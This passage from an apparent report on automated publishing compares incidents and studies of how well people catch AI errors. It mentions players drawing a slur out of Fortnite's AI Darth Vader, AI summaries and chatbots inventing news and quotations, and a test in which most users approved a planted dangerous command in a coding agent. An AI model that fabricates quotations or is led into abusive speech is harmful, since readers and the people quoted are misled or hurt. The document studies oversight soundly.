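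Both times can be right. Epic may have fixed the swearing by nine o'clock and announced the fix later, in which case the slur could have got past the first fix. Epic may also have counted from a later incident. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) quotes a separate message from Epic about a fix for the conversation that led to the slur. Fixing one reply at a time keeps the service running, but each fix covers only what somebody has already found, and thousands of players may have been looking for more.

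### Withdrawal and correction

Withdrawing an item stops more people from seeing it, but those who already have need a correction, which most of them may never see. If 6,000 people read a false story and a tenth of them return and see the correction, it doesn't reach the other 5,400.

The *Los Angeles Times* deleted the earthquake tweet, posted an explanation, and updated the story five times by late the next morning. Deleting the tweet kept it from misleading more people, but the explanation then had to go out as a separate message, which people who had seen the original might miss.

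Some kinds of release make withdrawal nearly useless:

- **Print.** The last chance to stop a newspaper comes before the vans leave. After that, every copy carries the mistake for as long as someone keeps it, and the correction appears in another day's paper.
- **Push alerts.** An alert reaches most of its audience within a minute or so, and people can read it without opening anything. The sender may be able to remove it from phones later, but only readers who haven't looked yet will benefit.
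- **Live broadcast.** Viewers hear a remark as soon as it goes out. Some of them record it, as players did with Darth Vader, and Epic's fix couldn't do anything about clips on other companies' sites.
- **Syndicated copy.** Each customer has its own copy, so the supplier has to reach all of them, and each has to act. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* would still have had the invented reading list if only the *Sun-Times* had removed it.

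As with syndicated articles, the source of an automated data feed can't withdraw what others have already published from it. The USGS could delete its own message, but by then Quakebot had turned it into a newspaper story that only the *Times* could withdraw. A quick retraction at the source achieves less as more downstream software publishes immediately.

### Five incidents compared

| System | What went wrong | Who noticed | Time until it stopped | What remained |
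|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quakebot, 2017 | Reported a 1925 earthquake as new | People who had felt nothing | About 4 to 25 minutes | Alarmed readers, a corrected story |
| *Nothing, Forever*, 2023 | Backup model wrote abusive jokes | Twitch | Apparently a few hours | Recordings, a 14-day suspension |
| Apple's news summaries, 2024–25 | Invented news under publishers' names | Publishers and journalists | About six weeks from the BBC's complaint | Misled readers, harm to the BBC's name |
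| Darth Vader in *Fortnite*, 2025 | Players drew out swearing and a slur | Players, who posted clips | 30 minutes by Epic's account, up to three hours by the public timeline | Clips on social media |
| *Fallout* recap, 2025 | Wrong date and a distorted plot point | Fans | About three weeks from launch | Some confused viewers |

The times are only roughly comparable. The range for Quakebot comes from disagreement about when the story appeared. Boing Boing put it at 4:51 p.m., and LAist, a Los Angeles news site, put it at about 4:30. The paper marked the story as wrong at 4:55. The times for Apple and Amazon start from different events, and nobody outside Amazon knows when the company first heard about the errors.

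Still, the *Times* was much faster than Apple, for reasons other than the software. The paper could edit its own page, and the error was obvious. Millions of people would have felt the earthquake if it had been real, and people wondered why no one was tweeting about it (Anchorage Daily News, 2017). Apple had to change software on other people's phones, and it spent part of the six weeks planning to label the summaries instead of stopping them.

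In all five cases, the first people known to have noticed the error were outside the company that ran the system. This pattern may not hold for automated systems in general, because errors don't make the news if staff catch them quietly or if nobody catches them.

The *Times* gave no sign of giving up Quakebot. The USGS added a step in which a person confirms alerts of this kind. Because this check happens at the source, it protects every subscriber.

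*Nothing, Forever* came back from its suspension with an entirely new cast, according to The A.V. Club's *That AI generated Seinfeld show has returned from its Twitch suspension*. Kotaku reported that the show's audience had peaked at nearly 20,000 simultaneous viewers on 31 January 2023. PC Gamer found that the audience later fell to between 100 and 200, and that the characters once spent at least five days walking into a fridge before anyone fixed them.

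Epic kept Darth Vader in the game after the fixes. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a legal complaint over the use of AI for the character's voice, which filters could not resolve. Amazon removed recaps for *Fallout* and some other series, according to the technology site Thurrott. This was sensible if the same process had made them all. Amazon doesn't appear to have brought the *Fallout* recap back.

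Apple restored its news summaries in iOS 26, with the warning and labels described earlier. A month after the release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* found no reports of new controversies. Its writer used to see about one inaccurate summary a week, across all apps, but could not recall any since the feature returned.

### When a fast stop can replace a check

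With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a check is worth its cost when an error that reaches the audience costs more than £216. A fast stop can bring the loss below that figure. If a is the audience per minute and h the loss per person, the publisher can do without the check when

minutes to notice + minutes to stop < (£216 − F)/(ah)

The advertisement with the expired discount costs the shop £8 per order and has almost no fixed loss. If an order comes in every two minutes, the limit is 216/(0.5 × 8), or 54 minutes. A shop that reliably notices and stops wrong offers faster than that doesn't need to check each advertisement first. During a big sale, with five orders a minute, the limit falls to a little over five minutes, and the shop should probably check each advertisement before releasing it.

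The relevant figure is the average time to stop an error, including nights and weekends. A team that stops nine errors out of ten in ten minutes but leaves the tenth running for 12 hours overnight takes 81 minutes on average. If orders come in steadily, that is too slow, even though the team would seem very quick during the day.

The shop also has to pay someone to monitor the advertisements. A person who costs £20 an hour and watches 100 advertisements at once costs 20p per advertisement per hour. After 15 hours, monitoring an advertisement has cost £3, as much as checking it once before release. Monitoring is therefore better suited to material that is soon over, such as live captions, than to an advertisement that runs for a month.

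When a crime report names the wrong person, no stop is fast enough if £15,000 of the £20,000 loss occurs as soon as the person's employer sees the story, because £216 − F is then negative. A fast stop is still useful alongside a check because it limits the damage from errors the editor misses, but it can only reduce the remaining £5,000.

A push alert fails the test for a different reason. Its fixed loss may be small, but it reaches nearly all its audience before anyone can react, so even an instant off switch barely reduces N. The switch does prevent the next false alert, which is valuable if the fault is likely to recur.

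If nobody checks an automated release, its errors can go unnoticed indefinitely. This is especially likely with personalised output such as Apple's summaries, because each one may appear on a single phone and then disappear. The lack of complaints about iOS 26 could mean that the summaries improved, or that people no longer notice or report the errors. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's summarising model on 900 social scenarios and found that it invented an association in 15% of them. The texts were artificial and deliberately ambiguous, as AppleInsider pointed out, so the rate for real alerts is probably much lower. But readers have to open the original story to discover that a plausible summary is false, which the summaries are meant to save them from doing.

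## How well people check AI output, and when they trust it too much

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But people get worse at a task they no longer do, and even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most investment in training.

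Editors who check AI drafts have the same problems. Someone who stops writing court reports will gradually forget which details tend to be wrong in them. When 98 drafts in 100 are fine, an editor can read all morning without finding an error that matters. Errors are also harder for editors to notice than they were for most plant operators, because a failing pump usually produces an odd reading on a dial, whereas a language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones.

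These conditions encourage automation bias. An editor may miss a fault because the software didn't flag it, or keep the software's version even though a source at hand contradicts it. Even diligent editors can do this. If a tool has been right 200 times in a row, it is reasonable to expect it to be right again, and people who expect a draft to be correct tend to read it as correct.

### A student newsroom

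Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, watched people work with AI drafts in a newsroom they set up within a university journalism programme. For 14 weeks, five paid students turned the programme's web articles into news reels, which are short, acted videos for TikTok. Their tool, ReelFramer, used the language model GPT-4 to suggest characters and key facts from an article and then draft a script. The students could accept, regenerate or edit its suggestions before filming.

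An editor, who was also one of the researchers, reviewed the reels every week and decided which were ready to publish. She counted an issue as major if the student had to refilm the whole reel, and minor if the student had to refilm only part of it. After talking to the student, she judged whether the AI or the student had introduced the issue. If a student edited an AI draft and left an issue in it, she attributed the issue to the AI.

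The students made 26 reels. The editor published 16, which received over 500,000 views. She attributed 11 of the 15 major issues and 15 of the 19 minor ones to AI. The most common major issue was an overly positive tone, which made light stories sound like advertisements and was inappropriate for subjects like homelessness. Other reels were too long or had too few facts. The minor issues included awkward phrases such as "a little bird told me", which is a poor way to attribute information in a news report.

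The students kept awkward phrases from the AI even though they typically rewrote about half of each script and had to speak the rest on camera. When the editor asked why, they usually answered, "I guess it seemed OK." Wang and colleagues suggest that journalists defer to the tool because they know journalism but are new to making this kind of video, so the AI seems to be the expert. Two professional television journalists who tried the tool in a shorter study also accepted poor suggestions.

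These issue counts don't show what share of faults the students caught, because nobody recorded how many they removed before filming or how many the editor missed. A student who let two faults through might have caught 20 others or none. The counts also don't show that the AI wrote worse scripts than the students did. The students used the tool for 20 of the 26 reels (77%), and the editor attributed a similar share of the issues, 26 of 34 (76%), to AI. One student made three reels without the tool, and all three had too little information to publish.

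The students did reject the tool's worst suggestions. These included a light-hearted script about domestic violence and, for another story, having the students play pregnant Black women, which they felt they couldn't do respectfully. Suggestions like these are obviously bad, but it is easy to miss that a script is slightly too cheerful and short of facts.

### Measuring the catch rate

To measure the catch rate d, researchers have to plant the errors themselves so that they know how many there are. Two 2026 experiments did this with programming, where it is relatively easy to tell whether a result is right.

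Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each. An AI agent wrote the code, and the participants decided when it was finished. In two of the tasks, the code passed an automatic test but had a defect that broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

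In 65 of the 71 cases, people made some check beyond the compulsory test. In 23 cases they made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work. In 40 cases they tested something related to the requirements. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 of those, and recognised what it meant in 30.

One task called for code to total a customer's charges, and the planted defect was that the code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a $10 charge and a $10 refund would, because the total should be zero. Rereading a summary to see whether it makes sense is similar to running the example again. To find a wrong figure, an editor has to compare it with the source.

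In 34 of the 43 cases where participants left a defect in the code, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A newsroom should therefore put little weight on an editor's feeling that a piece is fine. Asking the editor how thoroughly they checked may be slightly more useful, since participants rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the defect.

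Knowledge of the work seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so staff may not become better checkers simply by using the tools, and they could lose their own skills in the meantime. One regular AI user interviewed before the experiment said that their coding was getting rusty because AI now generated everything.

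Catch rates can be far lower when errors are rare and decisions come quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running each command. Partway through the session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

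Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who had answered 50 requests may have been people who approve things quickly. Still, the experiment hid a single error among dozens of harmless items, so it is closer to the work of a desk that checks match reports all day than the Python study is. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, lowering the catch rate from 70% to 39% raises the loss at which a check is worth its cost from £216 to about £387. At a 5% catch rate, that loss is about £3,000.

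### When people step in

People may still be checking AI output even when they approve most of it. In *OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026), eight people animated simple drawings with an AI tool that paused twice in each task, once after grouping the lines into objects and again after planning how the objects would move. Participants reached 32 of these checkpoints and immediately accepted the AI's proposal at 27. They stepped in at the other five, and changed the movement in four of those cases.

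These participants could judge the proposals easily because they knew how they wanted a bird to fly, and the tool drew the bird's planned path across the picture. They said they accepted a proposal if it matched what they had imagined, or if a small flaw wasn't worth correcting. They fixed local mistakes by hand, such as a line assigned to the wrong object. When a whole movement was wrong, such as when it went in the opposite direction, they usually asked the AI to try again.

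Participants took a median of 37 seconds on a movement plan they accepted immediately and 93 seconds on one they changed. Even with these changes, the AI typically cut working time by 71%.

Users of Claude Code are also more selective than their overall approval rate suggests. According to Anthropic, they approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents to them. This may be partly because plans are wrong more often, but users can also compare a plan with their own idea of what they want built. An editor can similarly judge whether a story has the right angle, but is much less able to judge whether its figures are correct.

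People want to approve some actions more than others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used an AI agent for five everyday tasks and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted it to ask before acting. Sending an email to a professor averaged 4.65. Identifying the right version of an assignment to submit, which the researchers considered the highest-stakes task, averaged 2.40, the lowest of the five.

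The students could look at the chosen assignment before they submitted it, but they couldn't take back the email. All 20 objected to the agent sending it without asking, including one who acknowledged having told it to send the email. This fits the idea that approval matters most when nobody can undo the action. Pochampally and colleagues caution that the tasks differed in several ways, so the students may instead have objected because another person saw the email.

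Wanting to approve something is also different from wanting to check it. The students' ratings of how much they wanted to verify the result by hand averaged 3.80 for the email and 3.35 for the assignment, and did not differ significantly between tasks. Similarly, editors who insist on approving every alert may want to keep control of what goes out but not read the alerts any more carefully.

### How trust changes with use

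People tend to give an agent more freedom the longer they use it. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it work without asking for any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, The Decoder reported. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with about 5% for new users. This resembles a shift from check before release to monitored release.

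Some of this is sensible, because a user who knows where an agent goes wrong can watch for those moments and ignore the rest. But one person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described a less deliberate change: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The coding data can't show which is more common.

This freedom is also safer in programming than in publishing, because a programmer can often run the code, see it fail and go back to an earlier version. A newsroom that reduced its checks in the same way would learn about many of its mistakes from readers.

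Trust can also fall with use. In *I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 16 digital comic creators to develop a story, design a character and draw it with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. After each step, the researchers asked the creators how much of that work they would hand over in future. In 28 of 48 cases, the creators wanted to change how much they delegated, and in 23 of those they wanted to delegate less.

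The writers mainly complained that they had lost control of their work and that the AI's ideas were unoriginal. They stated their intentions after a single session with models that are now old. Writers may also care more about doing the work themselves than an editor who processes company results does.

The newsroom students became less dependent on their tool too. An editor pointed out the faults in their reels every week. Every student's first reel needed major changes, but the last reels by two of the five needed none. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of that improvement. Still, people who approve hundreds of items without ever hearing what was wrong with them have little reason to trust the software less or to look for errors in different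 places.

### When a person improves the result

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Far fewer of the experiments covered creative tasks, so the evidence for those gains is weaker.

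Wang and colleagues cite an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with access to ChatGPT produced better ideas. But on a difficult task, they were about 20% less likely to recommend the right answer, because many followed the software's convincing but wrong analysis.

The meta-analysis also found that combining people and AI tended to produce better results than either alone when the people were better at the task, but that adding a person tended to make the AI's results worse when the AI was better. A publisher should therefore ask whether the editor is more accurate on the subject than the software. A local court reporter checking a crime story probably is, but a night editor checking results from an unfamiliar industry may not be, and could replace correct figures with wrong ones. As models improve, the software will probably be more accurate than the editor in more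 cases.

In the student newsroom, for example, review helped. An editor who hadn't made the reels found 34 issues that their creators had let through. She also had the authority to hold back a reel until the student fixed it.

### One Sheet and *The Future of Truth*

In early 2026 Mediaite, an American site that covers the media, launched One Sheet, a paid newsletter that summarised other media newsletters. In April, *Mediaite's Reporting Mess* (Darcy, 2026) described more than half a dozen errors in One Sheet, including apparently invented quotations. One Sheet had also given a journalist its "Newsletter of the Day" award for a story he never reported. Darcy founded Status, one of the newsletters One Sheet misquoted.

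Colby Hall, who wrote One Sheet, told Semafor that his use of AI was limited, mainly to copy-editing and organisation, and that the summaries and judgements were his own. He logged stories in a spreadsheet and said the recent errors originated when he entered the data. In one case, he had recorded his own misinterpretation as if Status had published it. Mediaite suspended him. He left the following month and called the errors "honest mistakes", according to TheWrap's *Mediaite Founding Editor Colby Hall Exits After Suspension Over ‘Editorial Errors’*.

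No public evidence shows that AI caused the errors, but on Hall's account the same thing could happen with AI-generated notes. Once a misreading is in the "summary" column, the finished newsletter will match the spreadsheet, and a writer can find the mistake only by checking the original article.

Hall and Mediaite also had earlier warnings. One Sheet misattributed a statistic in January, and Mediaite apologised in February for attributing false quotations to Status. Hearing about errors helped the newsroom students, but in this case similar errors continued until April.

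In May, Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth. The New York Times found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in it, as Dupré reported for Futurism. Rosenbaum took responsibility and said he had used ChatGPT and Claude during research, writing and editing, as he had disclosed in the acknowledgements.

The book went through more checking than most daily newsletters do. Rosenbaum said he had marked the information that came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker. Landymore, in *Man Humiliated by His AI Use Says He Just Can't Quit*, quotes him describing the checking as incredibly effective, "but not a hundred percent", and explaining how a mistake got through: "We look at it, it looks right." He may be right that the checkers caught most of the errors. But if, for example, the chatbots had supplied 70 bad quotations and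 the checkers had caught 63 of them, or 90%, seven would still have been printed.

A false quotation usually looks right. The philosopher Lee McIntyre said the book had not misrepresented his views, although several words in his quotation were invented. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica also pointed out that fact-checkers are used to assuming that authors copy direct quotations word for word. The magazine Wired said it had verified every quotation in the excerpt it published, so checking them was at least possible.

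Rosenbaum told Ars Technica that the errors showed how "pervasive and persuasive" AI systems had become. Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026) objected that an author who takes the credit for a book also takes on its risks. Both points are fair. Persuasive text explains why reading the quotations wasn't enough, but someone still needed to trace each one to a recording or a page.

### Ways to catch more errors

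Linking each quotation to the passage it came from would make it much quicker to trace. Ordinary software can help by searching the source for the exact words. A search of Status would have shown that it didn't contain one of the quotations in One Sheet.

An exact search wouldn't have caught another of the newsletter's errors. Brian Stelter of CNN had written about the difference between "internet whispers and investigative reports", but One Sheet attached his words to a different story from the one he was discussing. A person has to read the text around the quotation to notice that, and also has to open the link, because AI systems often cite pages that don't support their claims. For captions, the editor could listen to a line before reading the software's version, so that the text doesn't influence what they hear.

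A newsroom can measure how well its checkers catch errors by planting known mistakes in drafts. A manager counts how many the checkers find and removes any they miss before release. Airports test their security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. If the checkers find 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 46% to 88%, so a useful estimate needs many more than 20.

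The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as real ones. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task but only 8% in another. A manager who planted only misspelled names could easily overestimate how well staff find invented quotations.

Planted errors might also keep checkers alert by making faults more common. Participants in the Python experiment fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If alertness does fade that quickly, an occasional planted error won't do much to maintain it.

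Checkers also need enough time for each item. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline marks or the AI's known weaknesses. Some also liked to focus on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is probably a poor way to find errors.

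In the Python experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates the benefit of slower checking. More time also won't help an editor who can't read the language.

A second person can catch errors that the first one missed, and comparing their results gives an estimate of how many remain. Suppose two editors check the same batch separately. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 of the errors are on both lists. The second editor found half of the first editor's errors, so that editor's 15 are probably about half of all the errors, which would make 30 in total. Together the editors found 25, leaving about five. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting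 how many turn up in a second.

This estimate will be too low if both editors find the same errors hard to spot, which is likely when the errors are plausible. The editors also have to work independently. A second editor who knows that a colleague has already approved an article may assume it is fine, as the newspapers may have done with the invented reading list.

A second AI model is cheaper than a human checker and doesn't get tired, but it may share the first model's mistakes. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can have the same outdated facts or misread an ambiguous date in the same way. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 errors come from misunderstandings that the second model shares. If the second model catches 10% of those and 90% of the other 40, it will catch only 42 errors. A test that included only errors from misunderstandings the models don't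 share would have put its catch rate at 90%.

Asking a model to check its own work is likely to be worse, because any misunderstanding that affected the work will also affect the check. Several participants in the Python experiment relied on their agent this way, asking it to handle unusual cases or write the tests.

A second model is more useful if it gets different evidence from the first. If a speaker says that the water is "not safe" and the transcript has "now safe", a model that reads only the transcript can't find the mistake, but one that also processes the recording might.

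## Production tasks that run without a human check

Some production tasks never need a human check, and others stop needing one after a successful trial. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, ran such a trial in 2014 with its stories about company earnings, the profits and sales that listed companies report each quarter.

### The Associated Press's earnings stories

AP's reporters had been writing about 300 earnings stories a quarter, which mostly meant copying figures out of press releases and doing sums. In June 2014 the agency announced that software would produce up to 4,400 a quarter, each 150 to 300 words long, as Colford explained in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research went through company filings, press releases and share prices and put the numbers AP wanted into a data feed. Wordsmith, a program from Automated Insights,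 then turned each company's numbers into a story using rules AP's business editors had helped write.

An experienced reporter has a general idea of when a profit is far from what analysts expected, but AP had to give the program precise ranges, according to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*. With a hypothetical cutoff of 10% for a large gap, a company that earned 45 cents a share against a forecast of 40 cents would get the stronger wording, because it beat the forecast by 12.5%. The program also used such ranges to determine whether a missed forecast belonged in the headline.

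AP gradually stopped having editors check most of its automated stories. In December 2012, journalists began testing the software by comparing its drafts with the press releases to find bugs. When AP began publishing the stories in mid-July 2014, a person read each one before it went out. Some needed no changes and others had "bugs here and there", managing editor Lou Ferrara told Beaujon (2014). In October the stories started going straight to the wire, the feed from which AP's customers publish, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. By mid-2015 AP was producing about 3,500 to 3,700 stories a quarter, most of which no editor read before they went out.

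AP found and fixed bugs during the months of checking, so the rule of three applies only to the stories written after the last fix.

In January 2015 Philana Patterson, the assistant business editor in charge of AP's automated earnings stories, said that mistakes were rare, that nearly all came from numbers people had entered wrongly, and that AP made far fewer than when people wrote the stories (White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*). Later that year she told Nieman Reports that AP had traced only two published errors to the algorithm. AP had probably published about 12,000 automated stories by then, so the rate would be about one such error per 6,000 stories.

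That figure leaves out errors caused by bad data and any that nobody noticed, so the full error rate must have been higher. Patterson declined to give exact numbers for the comparison with human writers, and AP wasn't a neutral judge because it had invested in Automated Insights. But the comparison is plausible, because people are bad at copying and subtracting figures on deadline. AP's standards editor, Tom Kent, pointed out that reporters could easily mix up revenue and income.

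AP also kept its staff on the companies that mattered most. They always did extra reporting on 80 companies, and editors reviewed the stories on another 220 and sometimes added to them. According to Poynter (2014), most of the others would have had no AP story at all, and Ferrara thought three paragraphs about a company were better than none. For those companies, the software wasn't replacing a more careful reporter, so an unchecked story only had to be useful enough to local newspapers to outweigh the harm from its errors.

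### The Netflix story

On 15 July 2015, the day Netflix's shares began trading after a seven-for-one split, the company reported a profit of 6 cents a share. Analysts had expected about 4 cents, but the headline on AP's automated story said Netflix had missed forecasts. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* found that the story had compared the 6 cents with an estimate of 32 cents from before the split, when each share was worth about seven times as much.

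Business Insider's *Humans* reported that the story also said Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the beginning of the year. Shareholders had actually gained 103%. The program had compared the price of a new share with the January price of an old one. The new price was 29% of the old, but shareholders now had seven shares for each old one, worth 7 × 29%, or 203%, of the January value.

Investors don't seem to have been fooled, since the shares rose more than 10% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2015). But the *Los Angeles Times* and CNBC had carried the false story. Although AP corrected its story, uncorrected copies stayed online because its customers had already published them.

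Patterson objected to blaming automation for a mistake in the data. The mistake did come from the data, but the program had no automatic warning for implausible figures. The share price had dropped from around $700 to about $98 overnight. A rule to hold any story about a company whose share price had more than halved since the previous day would have stopped this one and would rarely have delayed others.

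AP's human-written story on the same results also got the split wrong, misdating it by a week, according to Liedtke in *Correction*. That was a much smaller error, because a reporter who knows about a split won't report that the shares have collapsed. AP had a reporter covering Netflix that day, but extra reporting on an important company doesn't protect readers from a false automated story if the automated story can go out first.

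A year later, the Associated Press's *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts* used nearly the same sentence about the share price, this time reporting a fall of 14%. The wording had also been sound in 2015, when only the number was wrong.

### Why templates fail differently from language models

Wordsmith could only choose among words and phrases that AP had approved and fill the gaps with figures from the feed. A program like this fails when the data are wrong, when a rule puts a figure in the wrong place, or when something happens that the rule writers didn't foresee. Quakebot, a *Los Angeles Times* program, reported a 1925 earthquake as new because its data were wrong.

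Editors can fix a template's mistakes permanently. In 2013 ProPublica used a similar program, Quill, to write profiles of 52,000 American schools. Most of the early drafts contained errors, usually a figure in the wrong part of the story. Editors marked up the drafts, and the developers changed the code so that the same mistake couldn't happen again. Before it was fixed, a mistake could appear in thousands of profiles, which also made it easy to find by reading a few.

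The number of possible stories is also finite. A template with ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether the company made a profit and whether it beat the forecast, can produce 1,024 combinations, and a patient team could read an example of each. Real templates have more choices, but editors can still test the parts. For a 2015 article about how a child's home county affects their later income, *The New York Times* used software to show readers a version about their own area. Its editors checked the prepared blocks of text and how well they fitted together in different orders. Checking the parts lets a newsroom publish personalised text safely without reading every version, which the *Washington Post* could not do with its AI podcasts.

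A language model builds its sentences word by word and can write a false one from correct data. It might describe a smaller loss as a profit, or add that bad weather hurt sales when nobody had mentioned the weather. It might also get one company right and the next one wrong, even when their figures are almost identical. An instruction not to invent explanations will make such errors rarer, but nobody can confirm that they are gone by inspecting the model, as a developer can by checking a faulty line in a template.

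Ordinary software can catch an invented figure by comparing every number in the model's draft with the data feed. It wouldn't catch an invented detail about the weather, or a draft that had the right two numbers but labeled revenue as profit.

Templates can't report anything the feed has no field for. If a company's chief executive resigns on the morning of its results, the template will produce an accurate story that leaves out the resignation. A language model given Netflix's press release might well have noticed the share split. But for thousands of short stories that nobody reads before release, a narrow program with predictable faults is usually safer.

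AP has been much more cautious with language models. In its 2023 guidance, *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett told journalists to treat a generative tool's output as unvetted source material. Troy Thibodeaux, AP's director of products and services, later described a firm rule that no AI content goes to customers until a journalist has reviewed it (News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*). AP was cautious partly because of the risk of errors and partly because some customers had demanded a feed made without any AI.

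AP's guidelines, revised in July 2026, still require a journalist to review all AI output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). MediaPost's short summary doesn't mention the template stories, so it is unclear whether AP still publishes those without review. Reuters also uses automation to speed up its financial news, and its journalists verify all AI-generated content before publication, according to *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026). AP's early success with unchecked earnings stories is therefore poor evidence for leaving a language model unchecked on the same subject.

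### Routine tasks where errors do little harm

Much of the work that companies can leave unchecked is less visible than a news story. The audience may never see the software's output, or may see it but be only slightly bothered by the usual mistake.

**Transcripts and tags for internal search.** AI transcribes recordings and adds time codes and descriptive labels. AP built a tool that transcribes new podcast episodes and alerts reporters to keywords. Reporters used it to find out what Kash Patel, then the nominee for FBI director, had said on more than 100 podcasts. The typical error is a misheard word, which can trigger a false alert that the reporter will notice on playing the recording, or prevent an alert without anyone noticing.

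Repetition makes missed alerts less common. If the software recognises a keyword 80% of the time and the speaker uses it three times, the chance of missing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. This calculation holds only if the errors are independent. The software may get an unusual surname wrong in the same way every time, so the reporter should also search for likely misspellings.

**Loudness.** Broadcasters want programmes to be about equally loud, so that viewers don't have to keep adjusting the volume. Ordinary signal processing can do this without AI. The European Broadcasting Union recommends an average of −23 LUFS, a scale that approximates how loud sound seems to a listener. If a programme measures −19, the software turns it down by 4 decibels and measures it again. The typical error is a correct average with a bad balance, such as whispered dialogue between loud explosions. The meter won't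 detect that, so a viewer may be the first to notice. This is much less likely if a sound mixer has already balanced the programme.

**Format conversion** turns a finished programme into versions for different broadcasters and streaming services. Common faults are a missing audio channel, jerky movement or subtitles that drift out of time. A one-hour film made at 24 frames a second lasts only 57 minutes and 36 seconds at 25 frames a second, so subtitles timed for the original would be more than two minutes late by the end. Software can catch most of these faults by comparing running times and counting audio tracks. It is less likely to detect a French soundtrack labelled as Spanish, but a viewer will notice within seconds, and the company can then replace the file.

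**Resizing for different screens.** Software chooses which part of a widescreen video to keep for a phone. Cropping from 16:9 to 9:16 at full height keeps only about 32% of the picture, so the software may cut out one of two people talking or follow the wrong one. A social media editor would probably notice this when posting the clip, and otherwise viewers will. Such mistakes hardly matter in an interview, but crops of charts and advertisements need a check because they can lose labels or disclaimers.

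**Audio versions of articles.** A synthetic voice reads an edited article aloud. The task is fairly safe because an editor has already approved the words, which isn't the case when AI summarises the news for a podcast. The voice may mispronounce a name, read "£2m" as two metres, or use the wrong sound for "lead", but listeners will notice most of these mistakes and can usually work out what was meant. The publisher needs to make a new recording whenever it corrects the article.

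In visual effects, **rotoscoping** means cutting figures out of their backgrounds. Software takes a shot of an actor and produces a mask for every frame, which marks the part of the picture to keep. A ten-second shot at 24 frames a second needs 240 masks. Typical errors are a flickering outline, missing strands of hair, or a hand that vanishes when it moves quickly. Nobody has to inspect the masks separately, because the artist who puts the new background behind the actor can hardly avoid seeing these errors, and people will review the finished shot before the audience sees it.

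### Automated cameras at small sports events

When an automated camera films a football match, no later stage catches its mistakes. The system films most of the pitch, and software finds the ball and the players and selects which part to show. This allows streaming of matches whose audiences are too small to pay for a camera crew. Without automation, these matches would usually get no coverage, as with AP's smallest companies.

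In October 2020 the Scottish club Inverness Caledonian Thistle used a camera with automatic ball-tracking to film a home match against Ayr United. The software repeatedly mistook a linesman's bald head for the ball, so the camera kept following him along the touchline while play was elsewhere.

A few seconds of this would have been funny and harmless, but the errors were not independent, because the linesman was there for the whole match. The club could have learned little about this risk from an average error rate at other grounds, since most of those matches would not have had a bald head in that position.

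The club had also recently replaced human camera operators with the system, and pandemic rules kept supporters out of the ground, so most of them could watch only on the stream. So the usual argument that imperfect coverage is better than none was weaker here than at a youth tournament nobody had filmed before.

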